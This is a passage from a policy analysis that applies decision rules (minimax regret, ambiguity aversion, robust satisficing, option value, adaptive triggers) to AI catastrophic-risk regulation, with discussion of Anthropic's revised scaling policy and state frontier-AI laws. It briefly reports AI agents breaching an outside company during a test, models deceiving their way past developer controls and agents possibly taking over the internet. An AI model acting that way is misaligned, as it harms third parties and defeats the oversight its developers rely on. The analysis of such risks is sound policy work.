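| High-risk | 440 | 341 | 0 |
| Displacement | 99 | 0 | 359 |
| Largest regret, first three models | 440 | 341 | 59.5 |
| Largest regret, all four models | 440 | 341 | 359 |

Like maximin, the rule favours licences under the first three models and the package once displacement is included, but here the package is ahead by only $18 billion.

Regret has the advantage of leaving out losses no policy could have prevented. In the model where nothing helps, the largest regret is only $60 billion, so that model would not affect the choice. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Maximin led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to a slightly lower 0.329. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret each year to help decide which electricity network upgrades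 to begin.

Minimax regret is not always cautious. Suppose licences made the risk in the displacement model 11.5% instead of 12%. The largest regret from choosing licences would fall to $309 billion, and the rule would favour them even though they would still make a catastrophe more likely under that model. The government would accept that danger for a larger possible gain under the high-risk model. That is sensible if the two models are about equally credible, but the rule would still favour licences if the displacement model were far more credible.

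Another objection is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a ban that costs $400 billion and removes 90% of the risk under the first three invented models. Under the displacement model, it drives activity abroad as licences do, and its regret is $859 billion, so the rule would never select it. But under the high-risk model, the ban's total loss is $500 billion, compared with $560 billion for licences. This raises the package's largest regret from $341 billion to $401 billion. Licences' largest regret is still $359 billion, so the rule now selects them. A campaigner who wanted licences could therefore get them by proposing a ban that nobody intended to adopt.

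Anderson and Zachary prove that this weakness is general. If a policy is the single best under at least one model, someone can design an extra option that makes that policy the minimax-regret choice. Adding the ban does not change the losses from the package or the licences. If the ban is feasible, though, one could fairly defend the rule on the grounds that the ban shows how much better the government could do if the high-risk model were right. The government can limit manipulation by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets, and by including only policies it could actually adopt.

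The rule can also give different answers when officials judge policies separately and together. Anderson and Zachary imagine two identical projects. Each costs 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead, and 4 in another scenario if it does not. An agency judging either project alone would go ahead, since 3 is less than 4, so two agencies working separately would adopt both. A single office judging them together would adopt only one, because doing neither could cost 8, doing both could cost 6, and doing one could cost at most 4. Minimising expected cost with fixed probabilities would not cause this conflict, because the projects' expected costs add up.

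When a planner can treat people differently, the minimax-regret choice is often a mixture, with some people given one treatment and the rest another. Manski shows this for two medical treatments when nobody knows which is better. In the invented example, the government could require licences from developers responsible for part of the risk and only reports from the rest. If the losses averaged, the best share of the risk to cover with licences would be 341 ÷ (341 + 359), or about 49%, and the largest regret would fall to $175 billion. But the losses might not average, because developers that needed licences might move their work to those that did not. The mixture could then do worse than either policy alone.

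Only the high-risk and displacement models determine the 49% in this calculation; the losses under the other two could change considerably without altering it. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice when a planner has n quantities to set. They warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that the worst cases behind such results are sometimes implausible in practice, and suggests revising them as data rule out some of the possibilities.

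### Ambiguity aversion

People often know something about the weights without knowing them exactly. Sunstein describes an urn with 250 balls, blue and green in unknown proportions. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Many people would prefer the same bet on an urn they knew held 125 of each. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing when the probabilities are uncertain. The decision-maker starts with a set of credible probability distributions, calculates each option's expected result under every one, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the invented advisers agree on 45% for the low-risk model, 40% for the middle one and 15% for the high-risk and displacement models together, but not on how to divide the 15%. The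 package has an average loss of $172 billion whatever the division, while the average for licences could range from $155 billion to $260 billion. Under the rule, they would therefore choose the package. If they could agree that displacement deserved no more than 2.4 of the 15 percentage points, they would choose licences.

Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that this rule gives the most extreme distribution too much influence. If two policies do about equally well at the extremes but one does much better under moderate assumptions, the rule may still select the other because it does slightly better in the worst case. Anderson and Zachary suggest limiting the set of distributions, for example by requiring an extreme scenario to be less likely than the central scenario it is based on. If displacement could be no more likely than the high-risk model, the worst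 average for licences would fall from $260 billion to $208 billion. The package would still be the choice, but the weight on displacement would be less extreme.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smoother rule in 2005. It keeps the weights but penalises policies that do very badly under some models. One simple version squares the expected loss under each model before averaging, so large losses count for more. With the original weights of 50%, 40% and 10% and no displacement, the package is as bad as a certain loss of $291 billion, and licences are as bad as one of $195 billion. Licences are therefore clearly better under this rule, although the package has a slightly lower average loss. The size of the penalty is a value judgement about how much protection society wants against being wrong, so better forecasts about AI cannot settle it.

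### Robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a decision rule drawn from Robust Decision Making. Under this rule, the government sets a standard for an acceptable result and picks the policy that meets it under the most models.

Suppose a policy in the invented example is acceptable if its regret is at most $10 billion. Existing law meets this standard under two of the four models, the package under three and licences under one, so we would choose the package. Without displacement, the package and existing law would tie.

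The threshold for acceptable regret can change which policy is favoured. If the government accepted a regret of up to $60 billion, licences would be acceptable under all three original models and the package under only two. With displacement included, no threshold makes licences acceptable under more models than the package, although some produce a tie.

Mogensen and Thorstad would judge acceptability by a fixed limit rather than by regret, because with regret, adding an option could change which policies are acceptable. They also argue that a fixed limit fits catastrophes better, since a climate disaster that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it. But the choice of limit can change which policy meets it under more models. If the invented government accepts a loss of up to $600 billion, licences meet the limit under three of the four models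 and the package under two. If it accepts only $95 billion, the package meets the limit under two models and licences under one. The government therefore needs a reason for the limit that does not come from the table, such as a level of risk that the legislature has already said it will not accept.

If a government counts the models under which each policy is best, it can penalise a policy for coming in several versions. Mogensen and Thorstad explain this with an analogy from elections. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% want the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly between them, letting the tax alone win with 40%. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this problem. A government can avoid it similarly by counting the models under which each policy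 gives acceptable results.

Counting the models that favour a policy may still implicitly assign them probabilities, because each model counts equally. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply for counts of probability distributions. If the evidence does not single out any distribution as correct, the share that favours a policy is not the probability that the policy is right. They admit that this reply fails when exactly one of the possibilities is true. The models in the invented example are rival accounts of the same danger, so counting them equally needs the same justification as assigning them equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude only that robust satisficing deserves further study, and add that it is too new to judge by its long-term results.

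### Matching the rule to what is known

The choice of rule should depend on what the government can defend.

| What the government can defend | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| One policy is at least as good as every other under every model | Choose the dominant policy |
| Weights that rest on evidence | Lowest average loss |
| Ranges for the weights, but no exact figures | Lowest worst-case average across those ranges |
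| A credible list of models and a fixed list of options, but no weights | Minimax regret |
| No weights, an unacceptable worst case, and little to lose by avoiding it | Maximin |
| A limit on acceptable losses, set in advance | Robust satisficing with that limit |

A government will usually have some information about the weights. It may not know whether the high-risk model deserves 10% or 12%, but it may have good reason to think that 1% is too low and 50% too high. It should use this information instead of treating every model alike. Ranges of weights are therefore the best starting point for most AI policies, and the government should turn to minimax regret only when the parties cannot agree even on ranges.

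If several rules favour the same policy, the government does not have to choose between the rules. With all four invented models, equal weights, maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing with a $10 billion limit on regret all favour the package. The choice changes to licences if the high-risk model is sufficiently more credible than the displacement model, or if the government sets a fixed limit of $600 billion. Officials should state their rule and any limit before they see the losses. Otherwise, they could pick a rule to suit the policy they wanted.

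## Using low-regret actions and policies that change with evidence

The invented government has so far had to pick one policy and keep it for ten years. A real government can begin with a modest measure, watch what happens, and do more if the danger turns out to be serious. People who disagree about AI may be able to agree on such a first step. But a modest first step can leave most of the danger in place, and a plan to do more later depends on good evidence and a commitment to act on it.

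### What "no regret" can mean

People who call a policy "no regret" may mean that it would be worth having even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, or that it would waste little if the risk turned out to be small. Some listeners will also take the term to mean that the policy would be enough if the risk turned out to be large. A policy can easily pass one of these three tests and fail another. The table applies the tests to the invented policies, with amounts in billions of dollars.

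| Test | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| Side benefits minus costs | −1 | −60 |
| Regret under the low-risk model | 0.9 | 59.5 |
| Regret under the high-risk model | 341 | 0 |

The package's side benefits alone don't quite justify it. It would waste very little if the low-risk adviser were right, but it would do $341 billion worse than licences if the high-risk adviser were right.

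An action is low-regret only if it does almost as well as the best alternative under every model considered. Many writers check only the models in which the risk is small. The package is low-regret under those models, but none of the government's three options is low-regret under every model.

The $341 billion cost comes from stopping at the package, not from adopting it. If licences followed soon enough, the government would have little reason to regret starting with reports. A cheap policy does harm mainly when it takes the place of a stronger one, for example because legislators believe they have dealt with the problem.

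### The list in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a list of "no regret" policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard it as a tool that people can keep under control. Because they may be wrong, they want governments to prefer robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail. Their list has three groups:

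- measures that strengthen society in general, such as protecting a free press and fair labour markets;
- measures that build the capacity to respond, such as research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and technical expertise in government;
- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, defences against known risks, reports of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

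Narayanan and Kapoor leave some policies they favour off this list. Promoting competition, including through open model releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and prepare to change course.

Their overall strategy is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. If better hospitals and emergency services halved the death toll of the invented catastrophe, the expected loss would fall by as much as if licences halved its probability. Unlike the benefit of licences, this benefit would remain even if the dangerous system came from abroad. But resilience works best against harms that leave most of society able to respond, and it offers little protection against extinction.

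The main objection to the list is that policies can help in every future and still fall far short in the worst one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stronger measures would backfire. They oppose most attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, including licences, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and such limits would leave many products relying on a few models with the same flaws. If they are right, resilience may be the best available strategy even where it is not enough. But if they are wrong, a government that stopped at their list could make the same mistake as one that stopped at the reporting package. The case against going further therefore depends on a disputed claim about licences, which the robustness of the listed policies is not enough to establish.

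Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use rather than its development. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption.

### The value of waiting

The strongest argument for starting small is that the government may soon know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about developing natural areas, such as whether to dam a valley. A government that preserves the valley can still build the dam later, but it cannot undo the damage once the dam is built. They showed that the chance to wait and learn has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even to a planner who is not averse to risk.

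Suppose a dam would bring $100 million in benefits. The valley, if left alone, is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million, and scientists will know which in a year. Preserving the valley forever is worth $90 million on average, so a simple comparison with building now favours the dam.

Suppose waiting a year would cost $10 million in lost benefits from the dam. The government could wait for the scientists' findings and build only if the valley proved worthless. The average value of this policy would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 180 = $135 million, which is $35 million more than building at once. If the scientists learned nothing during the year, waiting would lose $10 million.

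Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and both sides in the AI debate can appeal to it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are harder to change than people expect, which is a reason not to adopt strict ones too early. But nobody can bring back the victims of a catastrophe or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a reason to act early. A government keeps more choices open by waiting if it expects to learn a lot before any serious harm, and by acting if the irreversible harm might come first.

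If the risks and costs in the invented example are spread evenly over ten years, each year of waiting, with the package in place instead of licences, saves about $6 billion under the low-risk model and $2 billion under the middle one, but costs $34 billion under the high-risk model. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10% on the low-risk, middle and high-risk models, waiting saves $0.3 billion a year on average, so even slightly useful evidence would justify it. If 10 percentage points of weight moved from the low-risk model to the high-risk one, waiting would cost $3.7 billion a year on average, and the evidence would have to be worth at least that much.

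### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

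extra output now > μ × λ × η × K

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case. The chance that the sector could not switch back is η, and K is the total value of the damage and lost output it would then suffer.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. As μ falls, more sectors should switch to the new technology, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

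In the paper's illustration, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie mostly in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. But sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

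Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls far enough.

They advise caution in applying these results. An especially important assumption here is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting never slows learning. If people learn mainly through use, slow adoption also slows learning, and it may be better to let a few sectors experiment early. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if the technology stays similar. A decade without a disaster from today's AI systems would be weak evidence about the safety of much more capable ones.

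The model also covers the use of a technology rather than its development. Keeping an AI system out of hospitals and banks would not stop it from escaping from a laboratory during a test. The model supports gradual adoption where mistakes are hard to undo, but it is not an argument for or against licensing developers.

### An adaptive option in the invented example

An adaptive policy combines a modest action now with a stronger one that the government prepares in advance and ties to a stated trigger. Colorado River planners simulated such policies, in which new water-saving measures began when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a threshold.

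Suppose the invented government adds an adaptive option. It adopts the reporting package and spends another $3 billion to prepare expert staff, tests and a licensing law. The law takes effect only if a trigger is met, such as a finding by independent testers that a system can evade its developer's controls. Licences would still cost $60 billion, but would remove 40% of the original risk instead of 50% because they would start later. Under the displacement model, they would raise the risk from 10% to 12%, as before.

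The trigger is more likely to fire if the danger is real. Under the high-risk model, it fires with a probability of 80%, and the expected loss in billions of dollars is

4 + 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × (600 + 60) = 712

The 4 is the net cost of the package and the preparation. The next term covers the case where the trigger does not fire and only reporting reduces the risk, and the last term covers the case where licences begin. The same calculation for each model gives:

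| Invented model | Chance that the trigger fires | Loss with the adaptive option | Lowest loss with any option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5% | 7.9 | 1 (no new rule) | 6.9 |
| Middle | 20% | 100 | 91 (package) | 9 |
| High-risk | 80% | 712 | 560 (licences) | 152 |
| Displacement | 80% | 1,192 | 901 (package) | 291 |

The adaptive option is not the best choice under any of the four models, but its largest regret across them is $291 billion, the lowest of any option, so a government using minimax regret would choose it. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10% and no displacement, its average loss is $115 billion, compared with $127 billion for the package and $130 billion for licences.

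Other reasonable assumptions favour a fixed policy. If all four models have equal weight, the package's average loss is $474 billion and the adaptive option's is $503 billion. If the government leaves out the displacement model and weights the other three equally, licences have the lowest average loss, at $244 billion, compared with $273 billion for the adaptive option.

The loss under the displacement model is so large because the trigger detects danger but not whether licences would reduce it, so it fires just as often under this model even though licences make things worse. The government could add a second condition, such as evidence that developers would stay or that the licences would still apply to them if they moved. If this lowered the chance of licensing under the displacement model from 80% to 20% and left the other figures unchanged, the loss there would fall to $976 billion.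 The option's largest regret would then be $152 billion, and it would also have the lowest average loss if all four models were weighted equally.

### How much to spend on preparation

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare early by gathering information, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and writing rules that take effect only under stated conditions. Their best argument is that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger before it prepares may no longer be able to respond well. They accept that preparation would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious risks were appearing.

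They go too far when they say governments should spend almost unlimited amounts on such preparation. They argue that so much is at stake that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money and a 5% chance of some benefit would be justified many times over. This repeats the argument from p × L, but the size of a danger does not show how much a measure would reduce it. In the invented example, with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the ability to bring in licences later is worth about $15 billion. Preparation is a bargain at $3 billion, but at $20 billion the government would do better with the package alone.

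The value of research has a similar limit. If the invented government could learn which of the three original models was right before it chose, it could pick the best policy for that model. With the same weights, its average loss would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 91 + 0.1 × 560 = $92.9 billion

The package is the best fixed choice, with an average loss of $127.5 billion. Knowing the right model in advance is therefore worth about $35 billion, which is the most the government should pay for any research into which model is right. The adaptive option provides just over a third of this value.

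Partial answers can be worth nearly as much. Suppose research could show only whether the low-risk model was right. Ruling that model out would raise the weight on the high-risk model from 10% to 20% and make licences the best choice. That research would be worth about $27 billion. A study that could not change the government's choice would have no value for this decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. They point out that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI. In the invented example, evidence about this would be directly relevant to the middle model, in which a group uses AI to kill many people.

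### When the signal is late or wrong

An adaptive policy fails if the trigger fires too late. If licences began so late that they removed only a quarter of the original risk instead of 40%, the adaptive option's average loss would rise from $115 billion to $128 billion, slightly more than the package's. Some catastrophes might also come without any warning testers could recognise.

Anthropic has found such warnings hard to interpret. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds for its AI models. In February, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that these thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that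 the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

A developer can act on an unclear signal when the response is affordable. Anthropic says it added safeguards as a precaution in such cases, including filters to block dangerous requests, at a reasonable cost to the company. It found that persuading other companies and governments to act on the same evidence was much harder.

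Acting on every unclear signal is expensive when the response is a $60 billion licensing scheme. In the invented example, licences do more harm than good under the low-risk and middle models, so the trigger gives a false alarm whenever it fires there. If it fired half the time under both, the adaptive option's average loss would be $132 billion, higher than for the package or for licences from the start. A more sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms, so officials should set it according to the loss from each kind of mistake. They could also respond in smaller steps, inspecting more often after a weak signal and requiring licences only after a strong one.

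A trigger can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, because a legislature may need many months to pass an amendment. Because this gives officials more power, Winter and Bullock would limit the scope of that power and keep it under political oversight.

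### When nobody keeps the commitment

Even a clear signal has no effect if the people who promised to act on it change their minds. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

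Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

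People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a company insider, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. The policy did allow the change, but a promise that a company can withdraw when its rivals press ahead offers little protection in a race, when the public most needs it.

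An analyst should therefore include the chance that the government or company will follow through. In the invented example, the $3 billion of preparation pays for itself if the trigger leads to licences at least one time in five. This threshold is low because preparation is cheap and licences are very valuable under the high-risk model. But at a one-in-five rate, the expected loss under that model would be $866 billion, not much less than the $901 billion with reporting alone. Failing to follow through could also do harm if people had relied on the promise and neglected other protections.

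Anthropic's reason for withdrawing suggests that a trigger would be more reliable if a law applied it to every developer in a country. A company that pauses alone loses customers and investors while its rivals continue. A law that binds them all would remove much of the reason to abandon the plan, though competition from abroad would remain. A legislature could also make licensing begin automatically when an independent body confirms the trigger, unless legislators vote to stop it. They could still correct a false alarm, but the plan would take effect if they did nothing.

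Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, no incident had triggered the decision. A company can use a voluntary delay like this to respond to problems that nobody foresaw when writing a trigger. But governments and other companies cannot count on it, because the company decides each time whether to slow down.

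In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to slow it down. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

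A waiting period avoids part of the problem with Anthropic's old thresholds because it begins when a more powerful model exists, which is easier to establish than whether the model is dangerous. It also gives testers time to look for problems before the model is used to develop its successor. Fourteen days is probably too short for the laboratory studies that Anthropic said kept finishing too late, and even 90 days may not be enough.

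## Applying the steps to three AI policies

Real AI policies usually lack the cost and risk-reduction estimates that the invented example gave for every option, so the analyst has to work out what those numbers would need to be to justify the policy. The table starts the record for three policies being debated in late 2026.

| | Reporting and outside audits | Slowing frontier training | Restricting open-weight models |
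|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, pay for a yearly audit | Leading companies reach the next levels of capability a year or two later | Developers may not release the weights of their most capable models |
| Compared with | The same companies' voluntary promises | Voluntary delays by single companies | Open release within months of the best closed models |
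| Published cost | About $2 million a year for one California department; none found for developers | None found | None found |

Nobody has measured how much any of these policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### Reporting and outside audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a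 weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

The table draws on a comparison by a law firm, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
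| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's law was originally broader. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor objected that the bill was not specific enough, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's. Illinois then went further than both, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Its auditors must know frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie their pay to the audit's result.

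For the reporting duties, the alternative is what companies would do without a law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the California bill, quotes supporters who called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This is a good argument that the law costs companies little, but it also implies that the law changes little at first. Its main benefit would come later, by making it harder for companies to abandon those practices. That benefit is limited in Illinois, where a developer may change its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

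The same official analysis estimates the cost to California's Department of Justice at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate assumed the department would receive the incident reports, but the final bill sends them to the Office of Emergency Services. The analysis does not estimate what developers would spend, and Latham & Watkins gives no price for an audit. Early audits could be expensive, because the firm expects few auditors to qualify at first. It says financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

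The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, and states passed 131 of those in 2025 alone, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of the three policies considered here. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so this is a weak objection to them.

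An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including whether it followed its own safety plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines this plan as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer decides how strict those protocols are, so an honest audit of a weak plan could find full compliance.

Audits could still make reports more reliable. In the invented chain of steps for the reporting package, a developer that saw warning signs reported them accurately 50% of the time. If audits raised that rate to 75%, the package would remove 15% of the risk instead of 10%. Under the middle model, the extra 5 percentage points would be worth $5 billion over ten years, or $500 million a year.

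This benefit depends on what officials do with the reports. If the chance that the regulator acts on a report and prevents the catastrophe were 10% instead of 50%, the package would remove only 3% of the risk, even with audits. The largest fine, $3 million, is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company that must have an audit. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how developers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together when prevention fails. It proposes a public registry in which each would say in advance what it would do in specified emergencies.

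The reports may also leave out near-accidents. According to Latham & Watkins's summary of the Illinois law, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its way past their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a similar event unless the agents had used deception. A law meant to provide early warning should clearly cover such cases.

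No price for the audits is available, so suppose that ten developers each spend $10 million a year on them, including staff time. This hypothetical total of $100 million a year would be worth spending if the audits lowered the yearly probability of the example's $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. The table spreads each model's ten-year risk evenly over the decade.

| Invented model | Yearly risk | Share of the risk that audits must remove |
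|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.001% | 100% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 1% |
| High-risk | 1% | 0.1% |

Smaller disasters might also justify this cost, depending on how much damage they did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, or about 4% a year. If each event killed 50 people and did no other damage, preventing them all would be worth only about $20 million a year, at $10 million a death. If each did $100 billion in damage, preventing them all would be worth about $4 billion a year, and audits would cover their cost by preventing 2.5% of them. The forecast combines both kinds of event, so we can't tell from it which figure is closer to the true value.

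Congress may soon change the baseline. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A revision outlined in November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If a federal law required equally good audits, the Illinois audit would add little.

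The reporting duties are worth having if developers' extra costs are as small as supporters say. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. If the risk is around 1% a decade and audits cost $100 million a year, they are worth adding if they remove at least 1% of that risk. That threshold is low, but false assurance could easily cancel such a small benefit. Audits would not be worth adding if a clean result led people to trust a dangerous system and raised the risk by more than the audits removed.

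### Slowing frontier training by a year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

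He also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand. This is a plausible reason to expect more from a delay now, but it isn't enough to estimate how much more.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check whether it is keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has taken the first step alone. In his November essay, Amodei added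 an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these requirements as a minimum.

Nobody has measured what a year of extra safety research would achieve. Gan's model of the race between three companies assumes that each extra month lowers all later danger by about 8%. At that rate, 12 months would remove about 63% of it (0.92¹² is about 0.37), before counting the risk from systems in use during the delay. But the 8% comes from forecasters' judgement, so it cannot confirm Amodei's judgement. An analyst can instead assume that the delay halves the risk, and work out how large the risk would have to be to justify the delay.

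Nick Bostrom has studied what people lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when

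(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, x would have to be below 33%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so neither is an argument against waiting a year or two.

Bostrom addresses that question with a second model, in which the risk falls as safety research advances. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, but when it is higher, some delay is best, typically less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while people continue to die. Caring less about the distant future generally favours longer delays, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today.

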